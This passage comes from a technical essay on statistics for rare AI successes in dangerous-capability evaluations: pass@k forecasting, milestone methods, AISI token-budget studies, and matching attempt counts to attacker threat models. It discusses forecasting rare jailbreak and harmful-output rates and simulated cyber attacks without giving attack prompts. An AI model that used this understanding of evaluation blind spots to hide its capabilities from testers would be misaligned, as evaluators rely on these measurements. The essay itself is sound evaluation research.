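which statisticians call the beta-binomial distribution. The method multiplies these chances over all the tasks, finds the a and b that make the observed counts most likely, and predicts pass@k as 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b). A task with no successes needs no special treatment, because the formula doesn't equate five failures with a p of zero.

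They also change how an evaluator spends a fixed number of attempts. The next attempt always goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, or, if several are tied, to the one with the fewest attempts. A task that the model solves early then receives no more attempts until every other task has a success too. The rule favors hard tasks because easy ones contribute almost nothing to the uncertainty about pass@k for large k. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues show that the best number of attempts at a task is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)). This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so a forecast of pass@1,000 should concentrate on tasks that the model solves about once in 2,000 attempts. An evaluator doesn't know p beforehand, so trying the least-solved task is a practical substitute.

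They tested the whole procedure on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 programming, mathematics and jailbreaking tasks. In one experiment they drew a total of 10,000 attempts from these records, about 78 per task if there are 128 tasks, and compared the forecasts with the results of the full records. Their method gave the most accurate forecasts across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. On real data they couldn't easily separate the benefit of the sampling rule from that of the new fit.

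A synthetic test compared predictions of pass@1,000 made from only 256 attempts in total across 64 tasks. The root-mean-square error, calculated from the reported mean squared errors, was about 0.4 percentage points for the beta-binomial fit with evenly spread attempts and 0.2 points with the sampling rule. For the binned method, it was about 17 points with evenly spread attempts and 5 points with the sampling rule. The test favours the beta-binomial fit, though, because the success probabilities came from a uniform distribution, which is a Beta distribution with a = b = 1. It is also an easy case, since the expected pass@1,000 is 99.9%.

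### When hard tasks break the forecast

A Beta distribution implies that every task has some chance of success and that enough attempts will solve nearly all of them. Real task sets may include tasks the model can't do. Kazdan and colleagues tested a set of 100 tasks in which half had a 30% success probability and the rest were impossible, so pass@k could not exceed 50%. When they spread attempts evenly across tasks, their method overestimated success, because a short run of failures looks the same whether a task is impossible or just hard. As the total number of attempts grew, the overestimate shrank much faster with the sampling rule, which put most of the attempts into the impossible half.

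The opposite mistake is to treat very hard tasks as impossible. Suppose that for 20 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark, a model has a one in 100,000 chance of success per attempt. An evaluator who makes ten attempts at each of those 20 has a 99.8% chance of seeing no successes, the same result as if the model could never solve them. With 100,000 attempts at each, the model would solve about 13.

Singh shows that adding tasks doesn't solve this problem. The chance of failing k times, (1 − p)^k, contains powers of p up to p^k, so its average over the tasks depends on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k. With n attempts per task, the counts determine only the first n of these averages. More tasks make the estimates of those n more precise but give no information about the others, which the forecaster has to take from an assumed distribution. If the assumed shape is wrong near zero, even a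 precise forecast can be wrong. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit. They note that even with unlimited attempts at a fixed set of tasks, their prediction may not approach the true value if a Beta distribution doesn't describe the set.

Kazdan and colleagues' tests couldn't show how much this matters in practice, because records of 10,000 attempts per task can't resolve success probabilities below about one in 10,000. They note that large developers need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude higher than that. The sampling rule also helps little when most tasks are hard, because few easy tasks free up attempts for the others. Dangerous-capability evaluations often consist of a few hard tasks, so they are a poor fit for a method that must learn the shape of a distribution from many tasks.

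The assumed shape matters most when evaluators care about a particular task. If the model has failed 100 times and p comes from a Beta distribution, the chance that the next 1,000 attempts include a success is roughly

1 − (100 / 1,100)^a

This is 70% with a = 0.5, but 21% with a = 0.1. The model's record on the task is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the evaluator believes about other tasks. Either figure is still more useful than the 95% upper bound from the same 100 failures, which allows a chance of success as high as practically 100%.

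### Forecasting from the most effective prompts

A model in public use also receives far more prompts than an evaluator can write, and some will be much better than others at eliciting a given behavior. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how effective the best of many prompts will be. Their forecast depends on the few prompts with the highest success probabilities, whereas Brown and colleagues needed to know about the hardest tasks in a benchmark, where success probabilities are lowest.

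The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Jones and colleagues measure each prompt's success probability p and convert it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given value falls almost linearly once that value is high enough. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the score that one in n prompts should exceed. This is their estimate of the highest score among n prompts, which they convert back into a probability.

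In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p by a constant factor. For example, suppose that the top 1% of prompts reach a success probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% reach one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a fall of one third. The same fall twice more gives about 0.2% for the best of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the best of 100,000. (The real method uses ten points, not two.)

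Jones and colleagues tested this on several of Anthropic's Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments they measured only how likely the model was to write one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers, so they could measure probabilities far too small to estimate by counting successes. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250, for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so some of the remaining misses must have been large. The figure was 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict 90,000.

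The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the simpler one in 72%, because most ordinary prompts provide little information about the few most effective ones.

They also ran a smaller test that counted actual answers, with 10,000 prompts in all and 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. This is closer to what a safety team needs to know, but the test took at least a million answers, and an evaluator can't collect that many for an agent task that takes an hour per attempt.

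All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues point out that real adversaries adapt, and that the test set may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. If one prompt in 50,000 uses an unusual approach that works well, a test set of 1,000 prompts will probably not include one, and the ten highest scores won't reflect it.

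Another way to estimate a small success probability is to sample from a different model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with importance sampling, using an unsafe version of the original model that gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, and the average weight across all samples estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers. With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 5% chance of including a harmful answer. The approach suits behaviour that a model has learned to suppress. For a skill that the model rarely manages, an evaluator would need a second model that succeeds more often in the same ways, and any kind of success missing from that model's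 samples would make the estimate too low.

### Dividing an agent task into milestones

In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for agent tasks that a model never completes in testing. Their milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in order. The evaluators start the agent at each step with the earlier ones already completed, and let it try that step several times. They then multiply the success rates on the steps to estimate the probability of completing the whole task.

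Estimating the success rate at each milestone separately saves many attempts. Suppose a task has two steps and the agent passes each with probability 1/20, so it completes the task once in 400 runs on average. In 100 complete runs, an evaluator has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 tries at each step, the chance that either step shows no successes is about 1%. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, simulated this case and found that milestones cut the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 9.5 with roughly the same amount of compute.

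They then built ten harmless tasks with two to five milestones each, mostly puzzles, calculations and small programs, and ran older OpenAI models 100 times on every milestone and every complete task. When they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent had passed all the milestones in the planned order, the true success rate fell within the method's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. When they checked only the final answer, the true rate was above the interval on seven tasks and within it on the other three. On one calculation task, the milestone estimate was 56% and the true rate was 91%. On the hardest task, the estimate was 0.1% and the true rate was 3%.

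The reason is that the agents often took routes the evaluators hadn't planned. They completed steps in a different order, skipped some or guessed an intermediate result. In one problem, the evaluators expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. The product of the step rates counts only one route, so it is too low whenever others exist. This matters most for open-ended tasks, which a capable agent can complete in many ways. Højmark and colleagues consider milestones suitable for narrow tasks such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where an agent must download software, create a wallet and generate an address in that order.

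The prepared starting states can raise or lower the estimate. On the hardest task, Højmark and colleagues originally started the second milestone from the few successful first steps, which were of poor quality. When they started it from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, well above the 1% of complete runs that passed every milestone in order. Multiplying the rates is also wrong if the steps succeed or fail together. Suppose one run in ten can pass both of two steps and the other nine can pass neither. Separate tests would show 10% on each step, and multiplying them would give 1% for the task, but the true rate is 10%.

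Even a correct estimate for one run doesn't show what a persistent user could achieve. Phuong and colleagues reported that two early Gemini models failed all ten unassisted tries at every milestone of a four-milestone task. From these 40 failures, they calculated an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the probability of completing the task in a single run. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed these results and asked how many attempts a user could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They count each try at a milestone as one attempt.

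If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record covers up to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps the steps it has already completed, the record covers only ten attempts. Suppose each of m steps succeeds with a small probability p. An agent that loses all progress when it fails needs m successes in a row, so its probability of completing the task in B attempts is roughly B · p^m. An agent that keeps its progress needs any m successes, so its probability is roughly (B · p)^m / m!, which grows much faster with B. An evaluator who has seen only failures therefore also needs to know whether an attacker can save intermediate results.

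Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make both figures depend on two conditions. There must be no other route to the goal, and an agent that reaches a step by itself, even after learning from earlier failures, must never be more likely to pass that step than one that starts from the prepared state. Their analysis does not test these conditions, and experiments by Højmark and colleagues give reason to doubt the first for many tasks.

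### Measuring how much help the model needs

If an agent makes no progress on a milestone, Phuong and colleagues use their other method, expert best-of-N. At each step, the evaluators sample N possible actions, remove duplicates and sort the rest from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert picks the first action on the list that is likely to help. Picking the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), or 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 for the first three positions. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen actions across all steps gives an estimated probability for the whole task.

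This method lets an expert guide the agent through a sequence of actions it would almost never produce unaided, and nobody has to define milestones beforehand. But the probabilities come from a fixed formula instead of the model's behaviour. An agent that always puts the right action first still receives 1/2 for each step, so its estimate for a ten-step task can't exceed 1 in 1,024. Adding trivial steps to an easy task lowers the estimate without making the task harder, so no general conversion from bits of help to success rates can work.

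Højmark and colleagues found that expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, more severely than milestones did. In one task, the agent had to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it. The model completed this in 96% of runs, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%.

Højmark and colleagues suggest replacing the formula with a count. At each step, the expert records what share of all N sampled actions would make progress, then continues from the best one. The new estimate is the product of these shares, and on the doubling task it came to 98%. It tracked the true rates better overall than the formula did, but on another task it gave 24% where the model succeeded in 58% of runs. The count treats an unhelpful action as a final failure, although an agent may recover from it, and this error should grow as agents get better at correcting their mistakes. Continuing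 from the best action can also make later steps look easier than they would be for an unaided agent. Of the methods they examined, Højmark and colleagues trusted only complete runs of the task for critical decisions.

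## How many attempts dangerous-capability tests allow and what the limit hides

Complete runs of a hard task are expensive, so evaluators limit the number of attempts and the length of each one, usually with a token cap. Either limit can hide a capability. Evaluators may miss a rare success if they run too few attempts, and a model that needs 30 million tokens to finish a task will fail every attempt capped at 10 million.

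In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of both limits, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). The researchers gave recent models far more tokens than most published tests do, let them submit several answers per attempt, and repeated every task.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

The main experiment tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. All six models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. The benchmarks cover command-line tasks (TerminalBench), changes to real software (SWE-Bench Pro), expert-level mathematics (FrontierMath), clinical reasoning (HealthBench) and expert questions from many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE).

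McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's records from two cyber tests. One is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles in which a model proves it has broken in by retrieving a hidden string. Ten models had tried these, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The other, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Five models had tried it, with up to 100 million tokens.

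Each model in the main experiment made ten independent attempts at each task, about 23,900 in all. When an attempt exceeded 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older text with the model's own summary of it so the attempt could continue. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second model ended the attempt if three answers in a row meant the same thing. In five of the ten attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, while in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

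| Benchmark | Tasks | Token cap per attempt | Gain beyond the usual budget | Gain from resubmitting | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
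| HealthBench | 100 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| HLE | 100 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |

All these figures are averages over the six models, which differed widely. The usual budget is the upper end of what published tests allow, which is 64,000 tokens for HLE and one million for FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues give the FrontierMath gain as 11.7 points plus or minus 11.0, based on only 12 tasks.

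### Scores still rising at the cap

McFadyen and colleagues checked whether a larger token budget would have raised scores further. They divided the gain between half the token cap and the full cap by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) to get the points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. They treated a rate below one point as a sign that the score was levelling off. All ten models were still above that threshold on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, as were all six models on TerminalBench at 10 million.

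The threshold is low. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, a model makes 355 attempts, and it would pass if just two of them first succeeded between 25 and 50 million tokens. The fact that all ten models passed is more meaningful. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research, provides stronger evidence. Around 8% of the institute's cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and the latest models scored higher still with over 100 million.

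A token cap can hide a model's ability to complete The Last Ones, one of AISI's two simulated networks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, and no model AISI tested did so with a budget below 30 million tokens. Three of the five models in the study were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped improving early, apparently because it could not do the later steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had also levelled off, but at a high average share of the 32 steps. The version in the study was the first model to complete both networks from start to finish. An evaluator who capped attempts at 10 million tokens would have seen no completions, and the upper bound on p calculated from those failures would have been valid only for attempts within that cap.

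The token cap also affects how fast models seem to improve. AISI measures an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes four times in five. For the best current models on cyber tasks, the horizon was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the past year, the trend in this horizon was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Longer tasks need more tokens, from thousands for a task that takes a person a minute to billions for a week's work, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The 14-hour figure still leaves out rare successes. A task that a model completes one time in ten is well beyond its 80% horizon, but a user who makes 29 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

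### Why the blog and the paper give different gains

According to AISI's blog, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks.

Most of the difference comes from the token budget at which the counting starts. Published TerminalBench tests limit time instead of tokens, allowing ten minutes to 3.3 hours per task. McFadyen and colleagues found that their own models had used 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens by then, and counted only the gain from 7.3 to 10 million. SWE-Bench Pro tests usually allow 50 to 250 turns, which converts to 0.5 to 16 million tokens, so they counted the gain from 16 to 30 million. Most of the improvement reported in the blog therefore came within budgets that McFadyen and colleagues consider usual.

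The blog and the paper probably also use different units. The blog gives a gain of about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks. In the paper, the average gain was 11.7 points on FrontierMath over the same range of budgets and 11.9 points on HLE over a wider range. Since these scores can only rise as the budget grows, the same models and runs could not have gained 22 points, so the blog's figures are most likely relative increases. For example, a rise from 50% to 61% is a relative increase of 22%.

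Both starting points are reasonable. Anthropic's limit for Mythos Preview on TerminalBench was a million tokens per task, so some developers test at the low end. But The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives only a gain of "up to 25 percent" in its summary, which is hard to interpret without the starting budget.

### More than one answer per attempt

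Letting a model submit again helped on all five benchmarks, but feedback helped more on some than on others. On HLE, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback did not significantly affect whether the model eventually succeeded.

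On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 90% of the gain from extra answers came within three or four submissions. On these benchmarks, 92% to 100% of unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept repeating itself, so more tokens would not have helped unless something had prompted a new idea. On HLE, the same share of the gain took 12 or 13 submissions. The experimenters had removed multiple-choice questions to prevent guessing, but a model that knows its last answer was wrong can still work through a short list of plausible ones.

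Such feedback is realistic when the user can check answers, for example by running the code. McFadyen and colleagues say it is less realistic for open-ended expert questions, where few users would have the answer key. Feedback helped most on HLE, where a real user would seldom get any. The 3.3-point difference on SWE-Bench Pro is smaller but more relevant to an attacker, who can usually see whether a program worked.

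Even the condition without feedback assumes someone can recognise the right answer, because it counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

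### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator who can afford 100 million tokens could spend them on one long attempt or on ten attempts of 10 million each. Write q(B) for the chance that an attempt with B tokens succeeds. If k attempts share the budget equally, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q(B/k))^k

and splitting the budget pays when this is larger than q(B). Suppose that one attempt with 100 million tokens succeeds half the time. If an attempt with 10 million succeeds 10% of the time, ten of them together reach 65%, and splitting is better. If the short attempt succeeds only 5% of the time, ten reach 40% and the long attempt is better. On a task like The Last Ones, which no model completed on less than 30 million tokens, ten short attempts would probably achieve nothing.

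In the AISI study, ten short attempts did better on average than one long one on every benchmark, but the gains ranged from 2.8 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro to 28.3 on HealthBench. Splitting began to help at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, about 219,000 on HLE, and at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Short attempts suit questions that a model can answer quickly or not at all, while software tasks need many steps before any answer is possible.

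On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting a fixed token budget into several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. This does not mean that newer models need fewer attempts in a safety test, because with total tokens fixed, every added attempt makes the others shorter. If each attempt keeps its full length, an extra attempt can't lower the chance of at least one success. The result is a reason for evaluators not to shorten attempts in order to run more of them.

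The exact gains are less certain than they look. McFadyen and colleagues reused the long attempts instead of running new short ones, checking whether the first correct submission came before the shorter limit. They had at most ten attempts per task, so each task's pass@10 depends on a single set of ten. They also pooled attempts with and without feedback, reasoning that the first submission comes before any feedback. But the first correct submission may come later, after the model has learned that several others were wrong, so feedback may have contributed to successes on both sides of the comparison.

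The HealthBench result is the weakest. A language model graded the answers on a continuous scale, and an attempt passed if its best score was at least 0.38, the median. Measured against two stronger judges, the grader's errors averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 0.24. Because pass@10 takes the best of ten attempts, it tends to pick answers the grader scored too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out over many submissions, which is true of an average but not of the best of ten. If the errors follow a bell curve, an answer that deserves 0.30 would pass about a third of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would almost always pass. The real effect is smaller because the errors tend to cluster on the same questions, but some of the 28 points are probably noise.

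### Requiring two successes

McFadyen and colleagues also asked whether newer models solve new tasks or just solve the same ones more often. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent attempts solved it, so that a single lucky success would not count. With n attempts, the chance of meeting this rule is

1 − (1 − p)^n − n · p · (1 − p)^(n−1)

where the last two terms are the chances of no successes and of exactly one. For p = 10% and five attempts this gives 1 − 0.590 − 0.328, or about 8%. If one success were enough, the chance would be 41%. For p = 1% the two figures are 0.1% and 5%. When p is small, the chance of two successes is roughly proportional to p², so a task that is ten times harder is about a hundred times less likely to count.

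The paper describes the rule in one place as two successes in five attempts, but its appendix pools all of a model's attempts at a task. The main benchmarks had ten attempts per task, so a task with p = 10% would count 26% of the time. The cyber tasks had only five attempts each. For a task with p = 10% to have a 95% chance of counting, the rule needs 46 attempts, while a rule requiring one success needs 29.

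The rule makes sense for HLE, where a single success could come from a guess or a grading error. It is harder to defend for the cyber tasks, where a model would hardly ever guess a hidden string. Discarding a single success there removes the very evidence that a safety assessment needs.

Requiring at least two successes before a task counts as within reach also blurs the distinction the rule was meant to draw between reaching more tasks and solving them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models improve mainly in these two ways. But suppose an older model solves a task 10% of the time and a newer one 50%. With five attempts each, the task would count as within reach 8% of the time for the older model and 81% for the newer one. It would probably appear as newly reached, although both models could do it and only the reliability had changed.

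### What published tests disclose

McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 published accounts of tests on their seven benchmarks, including papers, leaderboards and companies' release documents. Of these, 34 gave no number of attempts per task, 42 gave no token limit, and 28 didn't specify how many answers the model could submit per attempt. The table below includes examples from OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, AISI's cyber tests, and McFadyen and colleagues' study.

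| Source and test | Attempts per task | Token limit per attempt | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5: HLE | Not given | Not given | One answer per attempt |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking: HealthBench | Not given | Not given | One answer per attempt |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6: TerminalBench | 5 | Not given | One answer per attempt |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro: SWE-Bench Pro | 1 | Not given | One answer per attempt |
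| AISI: capture-the-flag tasks | 5 to 10 | 2.5 to 50 million | Mean over attempts |
| AISI: The Last Ones | 5 to 10 | 10 to 100 million | Mean share of 32 steps |
| McFadyen and colleagues: five main benchmarks | 5 with feedback, 5 without | 5 to 30 million | Any correct answer within an attempt, then the mean |

The company rows come from ordinary benchmarks, where a missing number mostly makes products harder to compare. Companies have sometimes allowed more attempts in dangerous-capability tests, up to 30 per task at Anthropic and Google. But if a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average, even 30 attempts have only a 26% chance of including a success.

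The rule for combining attempts can matter as much as their number. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts at every task and makes ten attempts at each, it scores 65% when any success counts and 10% when the score is the mean. It scores practically zero under a consensus rule that requires at least six of the ten to be right. Consensus also works only when answers can be compared, which is why McFadyen and colleagues did not use it for tasks where each attempt leaves a computer in a different state.

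Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of the model's cyber skills, reports average success rates of 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on tasks that involve evading detection. Extra attempts could not improve the first result. They could improve the second a lot if Astra succeeds about half the time on every task, but not at all if it always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest.

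Some recorded attempts may also not be valid tests of the capability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 test transcripts and found problems including refusals and faults in how the models used their tools. If broken tools caused three of ten failures, only seven attempts are informative. The 95% upper bound on p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 35% after seven failures, compared with 26% after ten.

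### Three completions in ten attempts

Ten attempts leave considerable uncertainty even when some succeed. Suppose that a model completes The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The observed rate is 30%, and the exact 95% interval consists of the values of p that make such a result not too surprising in either direction. Its lower end is the p at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

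1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9 − 45p²(1 − p)^8 = 0.025

which gives p ≈ 6.7%. Its upper end is the p at which three or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time, about 65%. For a user who makes five attempts, these limits correspond to a chance of at least one completion between 29% and 99.5%.

The lower limit matters more for a safety decision. It shows that the model completes the task often enough for anyone who can retry a few times, which is good evidence of a dangerous capability. The result is much weaker evidence of progress from one model to the next. Suppose an older model had failed all ten of its attempts. If the two models were equally good, the chance that all three successes among the 20 attempts would fall to the newer one is C(10, 3) / C(20, 3), or 11%.

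The average number of steps completed can distinguish two models before either has finished the task. An attempt that stops after 25 of the 32 steps and one that stops after two are both failures, but they suggest very different levels of capability. The average can't show how often a model completes the last few steps, which determines whether the attack works.

### Matching the number of attempts to the threat

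A test should allow about as many attempts as the attacker it models could make. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost of about $80 for The Last Ones. At that price per attempt, an attacker with $10,000 could make about 125 attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once, while an evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. This comparison fits an attacker who works against a private copy of widely used software, because nobody notices the failures and a success is obvious. For threats of this kind, the test should allow hundreds or thousands of attempts and count any verified success.

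Attempts against a live system carry a risk of discovery. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting the defenders, who then stop the attacker for good. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, ends the campaign with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each failed attempt has a 20% chance of exposing the attacker (d = 20%), a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of eventually getting in, however large the attacker's budget, and one that succeeds on 30% has a 68% chance. Because discovery comes after about five failures on average, pass@5 or the mean success rate is a better measure of this threat than pass@1,000.

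But many attackers can avoid this limit. They can rehearse on a copy and approach the real target only when something works, or they can move to another target after being discovered. A criminal looking for any vulnerable company has as many attempts as there are companies. A small k is suitable when the target is unique and the attacker can't reproduce it, and evaluators should have reason to believe both conditions hold before they rely on a small k.

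When success is difficult to judge, the value of retrying depends on how often the judge is wrong. Suppose that a judge accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The share of accepted answers that are really correct is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The judge that graded HLE in the AISI study accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers, so f was about 0.05%, and missed 12% of the correct ones, so t was 88%. With p at 0.1%, about 64% of the answers it accepted would be correct. But that judge was given the official answers. With a false-acceptance rate of 1%, which may still be optimistic for somebody without an answer key, only 8% of the accepted answers would be correct. The mean success rate is therefore a better guide than the chance that one of a thousand answers is right when a novice seeks advice that is hard to test. A higher k is appropriate for an expert who could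 spot the good answer.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has begun testing them on work that is hard to judge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. If the models had produced a thousand more, people would have had to read them all, so the cost of human judging limits the number of attempts, k, long before the price of tokens does.

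### How far to raise the number

The main reason to use a large k is that developers treat low scores as upper bounds on capability, and ten failures can't support such a bound against an attacker who can make 1,000 private attempts. Falling token prices strengthen this reason, because the same attacker will be able to afford more attempts next year, while the published result will still be based on ten attempts.

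Running enough attempts to see rare successes can be expensive, but the cost depends on the task. A 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand success takes roughly 3,000 attempts, which would cost about $240,000 for one task at $80 per attempt, an extreme example, and $3,000 at $1 per attempt. In AISI's March 2026 results on another set of cyber challenges, a run of 1,000 iterations cost an average of under $1 for the easier challenges and up to $20 for most of the hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

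An evaluator who only wants to know whether the model can do a task can also stop at the first verified success, after 1/p attempts on average. Most of the money then goes to tasks that the model rarely or never completes. Cost remains an obstacle for tasks like The Last Ones, where evaluators may have to rely on forecasts or fine-tune the model so that it needs fewer attempts.

Evaluators also have to worry about false successes. If a judge wrongly accepts 0.05% of failures, the chance that it passes at least one of ten failures is 0.5%, and McFadyen and colleagues calculate 4.9% for 100. For 1,000 it is 39%, if the errors are independent. The only success recorded in a large test may therefore be an error, even if the judge seems nearly perfect in an ordinary test. Evaluators can check for such errors by reading every transcript that the judge accepts. If p is 0.1%, a thousand attempts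 produce on average about one real success and half a false one, which leaves only one or two transcripts to read. Cyber tasks that require a hidden string need less checking, although a reader should still make sure that the model didn't find the string through a fault in the test.

A more serious objection is that a large enough k makes almost any model look dangerous. If a policy required protections whenever a model succeeded once in a million attempts, it might no longer distinguish a model that helps attackers from one that wastes their time. A threshold based on the average cost of a verified success would avoid this problem, because developers could compare that cost with what the attacker in their threat model could spend. But they would still have to make enough attempts to estimate p.

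AISI now tests models at several budgets and is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which it would find by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising with more compute. This is a sensible way to choose the length of an attempt, but it doesn't determine how many attempts to make. If the institute kept to five attempts and required two successes, a task with a 1% chance of success per attempt would count as within reach about once in a thousand tests. Measured reach could stop rising while the tests still missed many such tasks. Once longer attempts no longer help, evaluators need to keep the length fixed and increase the number of attempts, at least on tasks where an attacker could do the same.

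## Why reinforcement learning needs groups that contain a success

A rare success matters in training only if it changes the model, whereas in a test someone only has to observe it. With GRPO, whether a success changes the model depends on the other attempts in its group.

### One training step

A GRPO step begins with a batch of tasks. The model makes G attempts at each task, and a verifier gives every attempt a reward r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In the simplest version of the method, the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the mean reward of its group:

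Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

The procedure then moves the network's weights a small distance in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log P(attempt i)

where P(attempt i) is the probability that the model would write exactly that attempt, and ∇ log P is the direction in which a change of weights raises this probability fastest. A positive advantage therefore makes an attempt more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the mean is 0.125, so the success has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125.

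If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0 and so is every advantage. If all eight succeed, the mean is 1 and the advantages are again 0. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls these silent groups. Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but that can't help a silent group, since its advantages are already zero. With success probability p, a group is silent with probability

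p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model succeeds at a task in 0.1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 99.2% chance of containing no success, and a group of 64 has a 93.8% chance. Tasks with success rates in the middle range are far more useful. According to *ThinkPrior*, a group of eight has a 99.2% chance of containing both successes and failures when the success rate is 50%, but only a 33.7% chance when it is 5% or 95%.

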